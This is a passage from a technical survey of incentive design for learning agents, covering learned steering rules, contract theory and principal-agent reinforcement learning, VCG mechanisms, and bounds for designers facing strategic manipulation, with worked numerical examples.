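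These bounds are useful only if the listed candidates are extremely close together. For the bound to be at most 1% of the maximum score over 500 steps, $\varepsilon_0$ must be at most 0.00002. In the two-candidate experiment, even average step sizes of 0.70 and 0.71 give an $\varepsilon_0$ of at least about 0.013, so the bound is more than six times the maximum score and guarantees nothing. If updates contain no randomness, any two different rules have an $\varepsilon_0$ of 1. Small errors may do little harm in practice, but these bounds do not establish that.

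The designer could use a neural network to represent a very broad class of learning rules, but Huang and colleagues expect their exploration method to become inefficient for a class this broad. They suggest exploration techniques from deep reinforcement learning, which scale better but have no comparable guarantees.

### Fitting a learning rule to a few observations

Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, estimate the learning rule without starting from a list of candidate rules. They study one-shot games and model learning in continuous time, so the rule gives the speed and direction in which the agents' action probabilities $x$ change. The designer makes small random changes to the rewards, typically records five observations, and fits a polynomial to them.

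Many polynomials fit five observations, so the designer accepts only those that satisfy two further conditions. Each agent's probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and they must change in a direction that raises that agent's expected reward. To impose the second condition, the designer must know the agents' rewards. Canyakmaz and colleagues prove that for any smooth learning rule that meets both conditions, there is a polynomial that comes arbitrarily close to it and satisfies the conditions almost exactly. They do not prove that five observations are enough to find that polynomial.

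The designer then uses model predictive control. It predicts the agents' motion over the next $N$ intervals and chooses the payments $F_s$ that minimise

$$\sum_{s=0}^{N} \|x_s - x^*\|^2 + a \sum_{s=0}^{N-1} \|F_s\|^2 + b \sum_{s=1}^{N} \|F_s - F_{s-1}\|^2.$$

The three terms penalise distance from the target $x^*$, large payments and abrupt changes in payments. The second term counts an offered payment even if no agent collects it, unlike the costs used so far. The designer applies only the first payment in the plan, observes where the agents have moved, and solves the problem again. Frequent replanning limits the effect of small model errors because each plan starts from the agents' actual position.

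In simulations, the method brought agents to the better equilibrium in a stag hunt. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to differ, unsteered agents circle the equilibrium indefinitely, but the designer steered them to it. Two other ways of fitting the learning rule, one of them a small neural network, worked less well with so few observations.

Most of the learning rules in these tests were themselves polynomials, which favoured the method. In the stag hunt, the continuous version of the natural policy gradient with a bonus $u$ for hunting is

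$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(3q - 2 + u),$$

which a cubic polynomial reproduces exactly. Random payments may also fail to reveal important features of the rule, as they did within 30 steps in the ten-agent test. Huang and colleagues built that comparison by adding random exploration to their own method, so it does not measure how well the polynomial method itself would have done.

### Steering very large populations

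Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, extend steering to mean-field games, in which each agent responds to the distribution of the population. The designer initially knows neither the transition function nor the agents' original rewards. After each round, it sees the population's distribution over states and actions, along with the play of one randomly chosen agent.

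The agents are not Markovian, but each has low adaptive regret (low regret over every stretch of rounds), which lets the designer treat the population as a single learner. Given the population's behaviour, an agent's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, and all the agents face the same reward function. The regret of the population's average behaviour is therefore the average of the agents' regrets, which is low because each agent's regret is low.

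Without the transition function, the designer doesn't know which distributions are possible, so it explores optimistically, steering towards the best distribution that is still consistent with what it has seen. If that distribution turns out to be impossible, the designer learns something about the transitions from the attempt.

Widmer and colleagues prove that the agents' average shortfall from the best distribution they could produce with a shared policy goes to zero. If the agents have no original rewards, the average payment also goes to zero. If they do, the target may not be an equilibrium, and the designer may have to keep paying to hold the agents there. The paper compares this payment with that of a scheme that makes the target stable by offsetting differences in the original rewards. The average payment is higher than under that scheme, but the difference goes to zero. These results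 assume that transitions do not depend on the crowd and that every agent sees its own state.

### Learning the agents' costs

The designer may know how agents respond to incentives in general but not what their actions cost them. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), each agent chooses a number $x_i$ within fixed limits and has a private cost that may depend on everyone's choices. In every round, the designer announces a charge $p_i$ per unit of $x_i$, and the agents immediately play the resulting equilibrium. The designer therefore has to discover only the agents' costs, not how they learn.

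Take again the agent with a private cost of $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ whom the designer wants to choose $x = 1$. The agent's marginal cost is $x - 3$, but the designer knows only that it has the form $\theta_0 + \theta_1 x$. At the agent's best choice, marginal cost and charge sum to zero:

$$\theta_0 + \theta_1 x + p = 0.$$

The agent chooses 3 without a charge and 2 with a charge of 1. These two observations give $\theta_0 = -3$ and $\theta_1 = 1$, so the right charge for the target is 2. If the designer bills the agent $2(x - 1)$ instead of $2x$, the incentive is the same and the agent pays nothing at the target.

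A charge can be too strong to be informative. If $x$ must lie between 0 and 4, an agent facing a charge of 5 chooses 0, although it would choose −2 if it could. The equation does not hold when an agent chooses one of its limits, so the designer discards those observations.

In general, the marginal cost of agent $i$ is $\theta_i^\top \phi(x)$, where the vector $\phi(x)$ lists powers and products of all the agents' choices. The designer records its charges with some error and updates its estimate by recursive least squares. For an informative observation, the update is

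$$\hat\theta_i \leftarrow \hat\theta_i - \frac{S\phi}{1+\phi^\top S \phi}\left(p_i + \hat\theta_i^\top \phi\right), \qquad S \leftarrow S - \frac{S\phi\phi^\top S}{1+\phi^\top S\phi}.$$

The term in brackets would be zero if the estimate and the record were exact. The matrix $S$ measures the remaining uncertainty and shrinks as evidence accumulates, so later observations change the estimate less.

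The designer must balance learning against steering. It announces random charges whenever the sum of the diagonal entries of $S$ exceeds $1/(t^\gamma \log t)$, where $t$ is the round and $\gamma$ is a constant in $[1/2, 1)$. Otherwise, it announces the charge that would be right if its estimate were correct. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the number of random rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}\log t$, which is about 13,800 when $t$ is one million.

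Vasileiou and colleagues measure regret by the sum of squared differences between the social cost in each round and its minimum. They prove that, with probability 1,

$$\|\hat\Theta - \Theta\|^2 = O(t^{-\gamma}), \qquad \text{regret} = O(t^{\gamma} \log t),$$

where $\Theta$ contains all the agents' parameters. A $\gamma$ of 1/2 gives the slowest growth in regret. Squaring makes small losses look smaller, however. For the ordinary average loss per round, this bound implies a rate of only about $t^{-1/4}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

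#### Noise in the agents' responses

The estimate is biased if random disturbances affect the agents' choices and not just the designer's records, because the observed $x$ then contains some of the same noise that disturbs the equation. More data does not remove this bias. To correct it, the designer announces each random charge three times. It multiplies quantities from two of the responses, whose independent disturbances cancel on average, and uses the third to check that the agents are well away from their limits. The rates stay the same, with regret now measured against a designer that knows the costs but faces the same disturbances.

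#### Costs of the wrong form

A wrong assumption about the form of the costs causes an error that never disappears. Vasileiou and colleagues simulated two agents whose costs were built from cosines, while the designer fitted polynomials to their marginal costs. The charges settled at a small, constant distance from the correct values.

The method also requires the agents' costs to satisfy a convexity condition that guarantees exactly one equilibrium for every charge. This excludes games with several equilibria, such as the stag hunt.

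### Unknown costs in a changing world

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose actions change a shared state, as when neighbouring countries' emissions add to the same pollution. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions. Each agent has a private target for the state, and its cost is quadratic in the state's distance from that target and in the size of its own action. The designer knows how the state evolves but not the agents' costs or targets.

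Play proceeds in seasons of fixed length. At the start of each season $h$, the designer announces taxes and subsidies that depend linearly on the state and on each agent's action. The agents then play that season's equilibrium, and the designer receives noisy measurements of the states and actions.

The equilibrium conditions are again linear in the unknown parameters, $\phi_h \theta = y_h$, where $y_h$ depends on the announced payments and $\phi_h$ on the states and actions. The noise is now in $\phi_h$, which distorts ordinary least squares. Suppose the true slope is 1, the quantity being measured has a variance of 4, and measurement noise adds a variance of 1. Least squares divides 4 by 5 and gives 0.8. Subtracting the noise variance from the denominator restores the correct answer. The designer does the same with a matrix $\Xi$, which it calculates from the known variance of the noise:

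$$\Lambda_{h+1} = \Lambda_h + \phi_h^\top \phi_h - \Xi,$$

$$\hat\theta_{h+1} = \hat\theta_h + \Lambda_{h+1}^{-1}\left[ \phi_h^\top (y_h - \phi_h \hat\theta_h) + \Xi \hat\theta_h \right].$$

(If $\Lambda_{h+1}$ has no inverse, the designer uses a pseudoinverse.)

Instead of alternating between random and calculated payments, the designer adds a random probe of size $h^{-\gamma}$ to the calculated payments in every season. If the state has $d$ dimensions and $0 < \gamma < 1/(4d)$, the average excess social cost over $H$ seasons is, with probability 1,

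$$O\left( H^{-1+4d\gamma} \log\log H + H^{-2\gamma} \right).$$

The first term comes from errors in the estimated costs and the second from the probes. Probes that fade faster disturb the agents less, but the designer learns less from them. The best balance is $\gamma = 1/(4d+2)$, which gives a rate of $H^{-1/(2d+1)}$ apart from the double logarithm. The average imbalance between taxes and subsidies also goes to zero, at the slower rate of $H^{-1/(4d+2)}$.

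The number of dimensions matters so much because the designer cannot disturb the state directly. Its probes must change the agents' plans, and those plans must move the state in enough different directions to reveal the costs. Ignoring the double logarithm, halving the bound on excess social cost takes 8 times as many seasons when the state has one dimension, 32 times as many when it has two, and about two million times as many when it has ten.

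## Paying agents when their actions or preferences are hidden

A designer can pay for an action only if it can tell whether the agent took that action. If the designer sees only results, it has to pay for results, which also depend on luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and they call a payment rule based on results a contract.

### One hidden action

Suppose effort costs an agent 1 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.4 to 0.8. A designer that sees the effort can pay 1 for it. (An indifferent agent is assumed to do what the designer wants, as is usual in this literature.) A designer that sees only the outcome offers a payment $b$ for a good one. Effort then earns the agent $0.8b - 1$ and idleness earns $0.4b$, so the agent makes the effort only if

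$$0.8b - 1 \ge 0.4b, \quad \text{that is, if } b \ge 2.5.$$

The designer pays $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2.0$ on average, twice the effort cost of 1. The agent keeps the other 1 because it could have earned $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1$ on average without trying.

This extra cost can lead the designer not to pay for useful effort. If a good outcome is worth $V$ to the designer, effort creates more value than it costs when $0.4V > 1$, or $V > 2.5$. But the designer earns $0.8(V - 2.5)$ with the contract and $0.4V$ without it, so it offers the contract only if $V > 5$.

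The cost also depends on how much the outcome reveals about effort. If an idle agent succeeded 70% of the time instead of 40%, the bonus would have to be 10, and the average payment would be 8.

Fines would remove the extra cost. A designer that pays 1.5 for a good outcome and fines the agent 1 for a bad one creates the same difference of 2.5, but pays only $0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1$ on average. Contract theory usually rules out fines, a restriction called limited liability. The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward. Garrido-Merchán notes that for agents that dislike risk, the best contract trades off incentives against insurance.

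With more actions and outcomes, the designer finds the cheapest contract for each action $a$ by solving a linear program:

$$\min_{b \ge 0} \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, b(o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, b(o) - c(a) \ge \sum_o P(o \mid a')\, b(o) - c(a') \;\text{ for every } a',$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of the action and $P(o \mid a)$ the probability that it leads to outcome $o$. The designer then chooses the action that leaves it the most after payment.

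Small mistakes in setting the bonus can greatly reduce the designer's payoff. If $V = 10$, a bonus of 2.5 earns the designer 6.0, while a bonus of 2.49 earns it only 3.0 because the agent stops trying. The required bonus also depends on the agent's beliefs. In the example, an agent that thinks effort raises the chance of success only to 0.6 will not make the effort for a bonus below 5. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies how a designer should adapt contracts as it learns these beliefs.

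With several agents, one agent's effort may raise the chance of success only if the others work too. Suppose two agents each have an effort cost of 1, and the chance of success is 0.8 if both work and 0.4 otherwise. Each agent needs a bonus of 2.5 for success to be willing to work when the other does, which costs the designer 4.0 on average. Both agents staying idle is still an equilibrium however large the bonus, as in the stag hunt where the designer pays for each catch. Thoma and colleagues use a neural network to design contracts for one-shot games like this. They knew of no earlier implementable algorithm for several agents.

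### Contracts over many steps

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) places a contract problem in every state of a Markov decision process. At each step, the designer and the agent both see the state $s$. The designer offers a contract $b$, the agent takes a hidden action $a$, and an outcome $o$ follows. The agent receives $r(s,a) + b(o)$ and the designer receives $r^p(s,o) - b(o)$, where $r$ and $r^p$ are their original rewards. The next state depends on $s$ and $o$. The designer and the agent both look ahead, so the payment needed now depends on what the agent expects to earn later.

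Their algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Start with any payment policy, such as never paying.
2. Find the agent's best policy, including how it would respond to contracts that the designer is not currently offering.
3. Find the designer's best payment policy against these responses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the payments stop changing.

The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both sides do the best they can from every state onwards, including states that play never reaches. If play lasts $T$ steps, the algorithm needs at most $T + 1$ rounds. At the last step the agent has no future payments to consider, so the algorithm finds the right contracts for that step in the first round. In the second round the agent anticipates those contracts correctly, so the algorithm finds the right contracts for the step before, and so on back to the start. In games without a last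 step, the algorithm may fail to converge.

If the designer doesn't know the world's dynamics, both sides can use Q-learning. The designer learns which action to encourage in each state and solves the linear program for the payment, adding the agent's estimated future reward to each side of the constraint. The designer therefore needs access to the agent's estimates during training. Ivanov and colleagues tested the resulting payments on random decision trees with 1,023 states, against an agent that always responded perfectly. The designer earned about 2% less than the optimum, although it encouraged the best action in only about 90% of states.

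#### The Coin Game

The experiment with several agents used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. Each agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, so taking the other agent's coins is profitable but wasteful. The designer wanted to maximise welfare with the smallest possible payments.

Ivanov and colleagues required the payments to make following the designer's recommendations a dominant strategy, because merely making cooperation an equilibrium can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Exact dominance would have required payments that depend on the other agent's whole policy. To approximate it, the designer trained with agents that either followed every recommendation or ignored them all.

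In training, the designer reached the highest possible welfare with payments of just over 30% of welfare. It then faced new agents that learned from scratch and whose internals it could not see. Welfare and payments stayed close to their training levels, and the agents followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. Paying the agents the same total amount as a fixed share of welfare produced much lower welfare.

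On a 3 × 3 grid, the approximation was not good enough. The new agents found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than following the recommendations, and welfare was no higher than with the fixed share. Raising the payments by 10% of welfare solved the problem.

In the Coin Game, unlike in the single-agent model, the designer saw and paid for the agents' joint actions. The experiment therefore tests payments in a large game with two learners, but not hidden actions.

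### Making later contracts depend on earlier behaviour

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the designer cannot threaten to withhold a contract that it would later want to offer. A designer that can commit itself in advance may do better. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, give an example with two decisions:

- First, the agent can pay a cost of 1/4 to earn the designer 1, or do nothing. The designer can tell which it did, and both choices lead to the same later state.
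- In that state, the agent can pay 1/2 to earn the designer 2 for certain, pay 1/8 for a 50% chance of earning it 2, or do nothing.

At the second decision, the designer must pay 3/4 to get the certain result. The agent could earn 1/4 from the cheaper action (half the payment, minus 1/8), so the action that guarantees the result must leave the agent at least 1/4 after it covers its cost.

If payments depend only on the current state, the designer also has to pay 1/4 at the first decision and earns $3/4 + 5/4 = 2$ in total. If the designer instead pays nothing at first and offers the second contract only to an agent that chose the costly action, the 1/4 that the agent keeps later also compensates it for the first cost, and the designer earns $1 + 5/4 = 9/4$.

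Such threats can also hurt both sides. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, threatening to pay nothing after a bad outcome raises the designer's expected earnings from 1 to 1.04. But the bad outcome occurs 10% of the time even if the agent does its best, and both sides then lose what a new contract would have earned them. An agent that is still learning would trigger the threat more often.

Using the history also makes the computation easier. Bollini and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find even an approximately best policy that depends only on the state and the time step. Finding a nearly optimal history-dependent policy takes polynomial time, because the designer can replace the full history with the current state and one number, a promise of how much the agent can expect to earn from then on. In the example, the promise in the later state is 1/4 after the costly action and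 0 otherwise.

The algorithm rounds promises to a grid and works backwards from the last step. Because of the rounding, the agent might gain up to a small amount $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. To correct this, the designer replaces each payment $p$ with

$$p' = (1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon})\, p + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, r,$$

where $r$ is the designer's own reward from that outcome. The agent now has a small stake in the designer's success, so any remaining disobedience cannot cost the designer much. With $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the designer loses at most $(H+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, that is 0.11.

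### Learning which contracts work

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows the world or can train in a simulator. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a designer that learns from repeated plays with a real agent. The designer must learn both which actions are worth paying for and the payment at which the agent changes its action. Its regret is its total loss compared with always using the best contracts.

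| Does the agent look ahead? | Are its actions hidden? | Does the designer know its costs? | Regret over $T$ plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | $T^{1/2}$ |
| No | Yes | No | $T^{2/3}$ |
| No | Yes | Yes | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | $T^{1/2}$ |

These rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Over a million plays, $T^{1/2}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The result for an agent that looks ahead needs further technical assumptions.

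The agent's action is hidden here only in the sense that the designer cannot base a payment on it. The designer sees the action after paying, which makes learning much easier than if it had to infer actions from outcomes. Wu and colleagues also assume that the designer can observe the agent's type. They cite earlier work by Banghua Zhu and colleagues in which a hidden type determines the agent's costs and results, and regret becomes almost proportional to $T$ when there are many possible outcomes.

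Wu and colleagues compute the best contracts for a known world in polynomial time by working backwards. This is consistent with the hardness result of Bollini and colleagues, who point out that such methods find subgame-perfect contracts, which exclude threats.

#### A learning designer and a learning agent

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, lets the agent learn too. The designer sees the agent's actions but does not know its rewards. In the first phase, it searches for the smallest payment that makes each action acceptable in each state:

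$$\tau_s(a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the agent's total future reward without payments. The designer finds it by repeated halving, as in Learn-Compute-Steer, and tests each payment over a batch of plays.

In the second phase, the designer runs its own learning algorithm on its rewards minus the estimated payments. Each payment equals what the agent gives up, so a designer that maximises its net reward also maximises welfare, which here includes the designer's reward. Helou proves that average welfare approaches the optimum if the agent has low regret and every state comes up often enough during the search. If the agent's regret grows as $T^{1/2}$, the bound on lost welfare grows faster than $T^{1/2}$, because each batch must be long enough for the agent to respond.

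The paper defines low regret by comparing the agent with the policy that is best for its original rewards, so an agent that ignored the payments would count as having low regret. But the result needs a comparison that includes the payments.

Despite the paper's title, the theorem covers only one designer and one agent. The simulation also has a single agent, which can either move quickly and pollute or take a costly detour that reduces pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour raised welfare and lowered pollution, but the simulation did not use the two-phase method. For several agents, Helou cites work by Antoine Scheid and colleagues showing that local payments are enough to steer players connected in a tree to the best joint action.

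#### The state is still public

All of these models with many steps leave out an important part of partial observability, because everyone sees the state.

| Model | Agents | What the designer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues, main model | One | Actions |
| Ivanov and colleagues, Coin Game | Two | Nothing about the play; the new agents' internals |
| Bollini and colleagues | One | Actions |
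| Wu and colleagues | One | Actions, until after it has paid |
| Helou | One | The agent's rewards and learning rule |

A hidden state can change which payment is best. In the one-step example, suppose effort helps only half the time, and only the agent knows when. When effort doesn't help, the chance of success stays at 0.4. If the designer pays 2.5 for a good outcome, the agent works only when effort helps, and the average payment is 1.5. If the designer can see effort and pays just over 1 for it, the agent always works. The success rate is still 60% and the designer pays less, but half the effort is wasted. Paying for outcomes avoids this waste by letting the agent use what it knows. Ivanov and colleagues leave the extension to agents with different observations for future work.

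### Getting agents to report what they want

A designer that does not know the agents' preferences can ask them, but agents may lie to get a better result. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism makes honesty each agent's best strategy by charging each agent for the harm it causes the others.

Suppose two agents must share one of two options, and each knows only its own values.

| | Option A | Option B |
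|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The designer asks the agents for their values and picks the option with the highest reported total, which is B. Without agent 2, the designer would have picked A, which is worth 6 to agent 1, while B is worth only 3. Agent 2 therefore pays the difference of 3 and is left with 4. Agent 1 pays nothing, because the designer would have picked B for agent 2 anyway.

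Agent 1 could get A by claiming that A is worth, say, 9, but it would then pay $7 - 2 = 5$ for the harm to agent 2. That would leave it with $6 - 5 = 1$ instead of the 3 it gets by telling the truth. If agent 2 understated the value of B by enough to avoid the charge, the designer would pick A, and agent 2 would get 2 instead of 4.

In general, if $v_j(o)$ is agent $j$'s reported value for option $o$ and $o^*$ is the option with the highest total, agent $i$ pays

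$$t_i = \max_o \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(o) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(o^*).$$

The first term does not depend on agent $i$'s report. Subtracting the charge from the agent's own value therefore leaves it with the total value of the chosen option minus a constant. If the agent reports honestly, the designer maximises this total, whatever the others report. Garrido-Merchán points out that the charge has the same form as the difference reward, with the agent's absence as the default. Unlike the difference reward, the charge also allows the others to switch to a different option when the agent is absent.

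This designer has more power than one that can only change rewards, because it also chooses the option. It also collects money from the agents. If it may only pay agents, it can give each one a fixed sum large enough to cover any charge, but this may be expensive.

### Preferences that change over time

In a longer game, agents receive new private information and current choices affect later options, so the charge must include future harm. If choosing B now means that the group must also use B in the next round, agent 1 loses another 3 because of agent 2, and agent 2 should pay 6 in total, ignoring discounting.

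Ruggiero Cavallo, David Parkes and Satinder Singh (2006) extended VCG to agents whose private states change according to known probabilities. Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki (2010) designed a version in which agents report and pay in every period, and no agent ever gains by lying or leaving as long as the others are honest. Susan Athey and Ilya Segal (2013) found payments that achieve the efficient result and sum to zero across the agents, so no outsider has to add or remove money.

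*Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) describes a simpler case in which the agents report their reward functions and the designer chooses the policy for a whole Markov decision process. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, reporting honestly is best for each agent whatever the others report, no honest agent loses by taking part, and the policy maximises welfare. When the process has only one step, the mechanism is the ordinary VCG mechanism.

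Truthful reports can give the designer information that no single agent has. If the designer also chooses the joint action, this comes close to pooled control. But the standard results assume that an agent's private information affects only its own rewards. That assumption fails in the L/R example, where agent 2's reward depends on a state that only agent 1 sees.

A designer that doesn't know the world's dynamics has to learn both the best policy and what to charge each agent. To calculate an agent's charge, it needs to know which policy would be best if that agent were absent. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) presents an algorithm that learns both the policy and the charges from scratch, with average losses that go to zero for the designer, the agents and the group. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) considers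 a long series of auctions whose length the seller may not know.

### Why learning agents strain these assumptions

Truthful mechanisms rely on agents reporting how much they value each option, which learning agents may not know yet. They learn an option's value by trying it, but the designer decides which options they try. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020) studies this case, with agents reporting their rewards after each round. An agent can gain by misreporting, but if the others are honest, its average gain approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The paper describes the method as only weak protection, against simple tricks such as exaggerating the rewards from certain options.

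Even agents that know their values have to learn that reporting them honestly is in their interest, and they may get little evidence of this. In the example with options A and B, if agent 1 is honest, agent 2 gets B for 3 with any report for B above 5. Reports of 6, 7 and 100 earn it the same reward, so a learner has no reason to choose the honest report of 7.

Agents can also settle on dishonest reports that they never regret. Suppose agent 1 reports 20 for A, and agent 2 reports only 2 for B. The designer picks A and charges nobody. Agent 1 gets 6, the most it can get. Agent 2 gets 2, but to get B, it would have to report more than 19 and pay 17, far more than B is worth to it. Neither can gain by changing its report, so total value stays at 8 instead of 10. Because honesty is only weakly dominant, low-regret learners can remain in this bad equilibrium, just as both hunters can keep gathering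 when the designer pays only a lone hunter.

### Agents that mislead a learning designer

When a designer learns how much to pay from an agent's behaviour, the agent may accept a loss now to earn larger payments later. Suppose an agent would take an action for a payment of 1. The designer doesn't know this and tests an offer of 1.5 for 100 rounds. The agent gives up $100 \times 0.5 = 50$ by refusing. But if the designer concludes that it has to pay 2 for the next 10,000 rounds, the agent earns 10,000 more than it would at a payment of 1.

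Designers that learn by paying usually rule out this behaviour by assumption, as Yorulmaz and Başar do by requiring low regret within each test.

In *Learning to Lead* (2025), Yuchen Wu, Xinyi Zhong and Zhuoran Yang allow the agent to plan ahead. The agent has a private type, private rewards and hidden actions, and it may lie about its type. The designer sees only the reported type and its own rewards. The designer's main protection is to wait before using what it has learned, which makes deception less attractive because the agent discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 10 that arrives 50 rounds later is worth only about 0.05 today. The designer can work out the agent's preferences by varying its offers and observing how the agent's reports change. Over $T$ rounds, the designer's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so its average loss per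 round goes to zero.

#### A budget for manipulation

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how the designer's loss depends on how much the agent can manipulate. Their model has one designer and one agent, who contribute amounts $u$ and $v$ to a job. Only the agent knows the size of the job, $\zeta$. The agent's cost is

$$(\zeta - u - v)^2 + v^2,$$

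and the designer's is

$$(\zeta - u - v)^2 + 2u^2 + \beta v^2.$$

The designer and the agent both want the job done, but each would like the other to do more of it. The designer announces how much it will contribute depending on the agent's contribution and the designer's current estimate of $\zeta$, instead of offering money. It observes the agent's contribution with some noise and updates the estimate after every round.

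An honest agent picks the contribution that minimises its cost in the current round. A strategic one may want to distort the estimate. For $\beta = 1.5$, it would like the designer to believe that the job is three times its true size, because the designer would then do all of it. The agent has to choose a worse contribution now to push the estimate in that direction. Güçlü and colleagues limit the expected sum of its squared deviations, multiplied by a constant, to a budget $C_T$. They prove that in the worst case the designer's regret is of order

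$$\max\{\log T,\; \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

If the budget grows no faster than $\log T$, manipulation does not change the rate. If it grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so does the regret, and the average loss goes to zero. But if the budget allows a constant amount of manipulation per round, the worst-case average loss does not go to zero.

The designer can achieve this rate without knowing the budget by averaging the job sizes that the agent's past contributions would imply if the agent were honest. No other way of estimating $\zeta$ can do better in order of magnitude. The proof keeps the formula for the designer's contribution fixed, so it leaves open whether a different formula would help. The limit arises because, if the designer could reliably tell two similar job sizes apart, an agent with one size would profit by behaving as if it had the other. This holds even if the agent is not perfectly rational.

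A little manipulation can help a designer that underestimates the job. Suppose $\beta = 1.5$ and the designer uses only the latest observation, with a rule that estimates the job at 46% of its true size on average. An agent that exaggerates the job partly corrects this error. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the designer's average loss falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget of 0.01, it rises to 0.155, because the agent's distorted contributions add more loss than the better estimate removes. For $\beta = 2$, even a little manipulation increases the loss.
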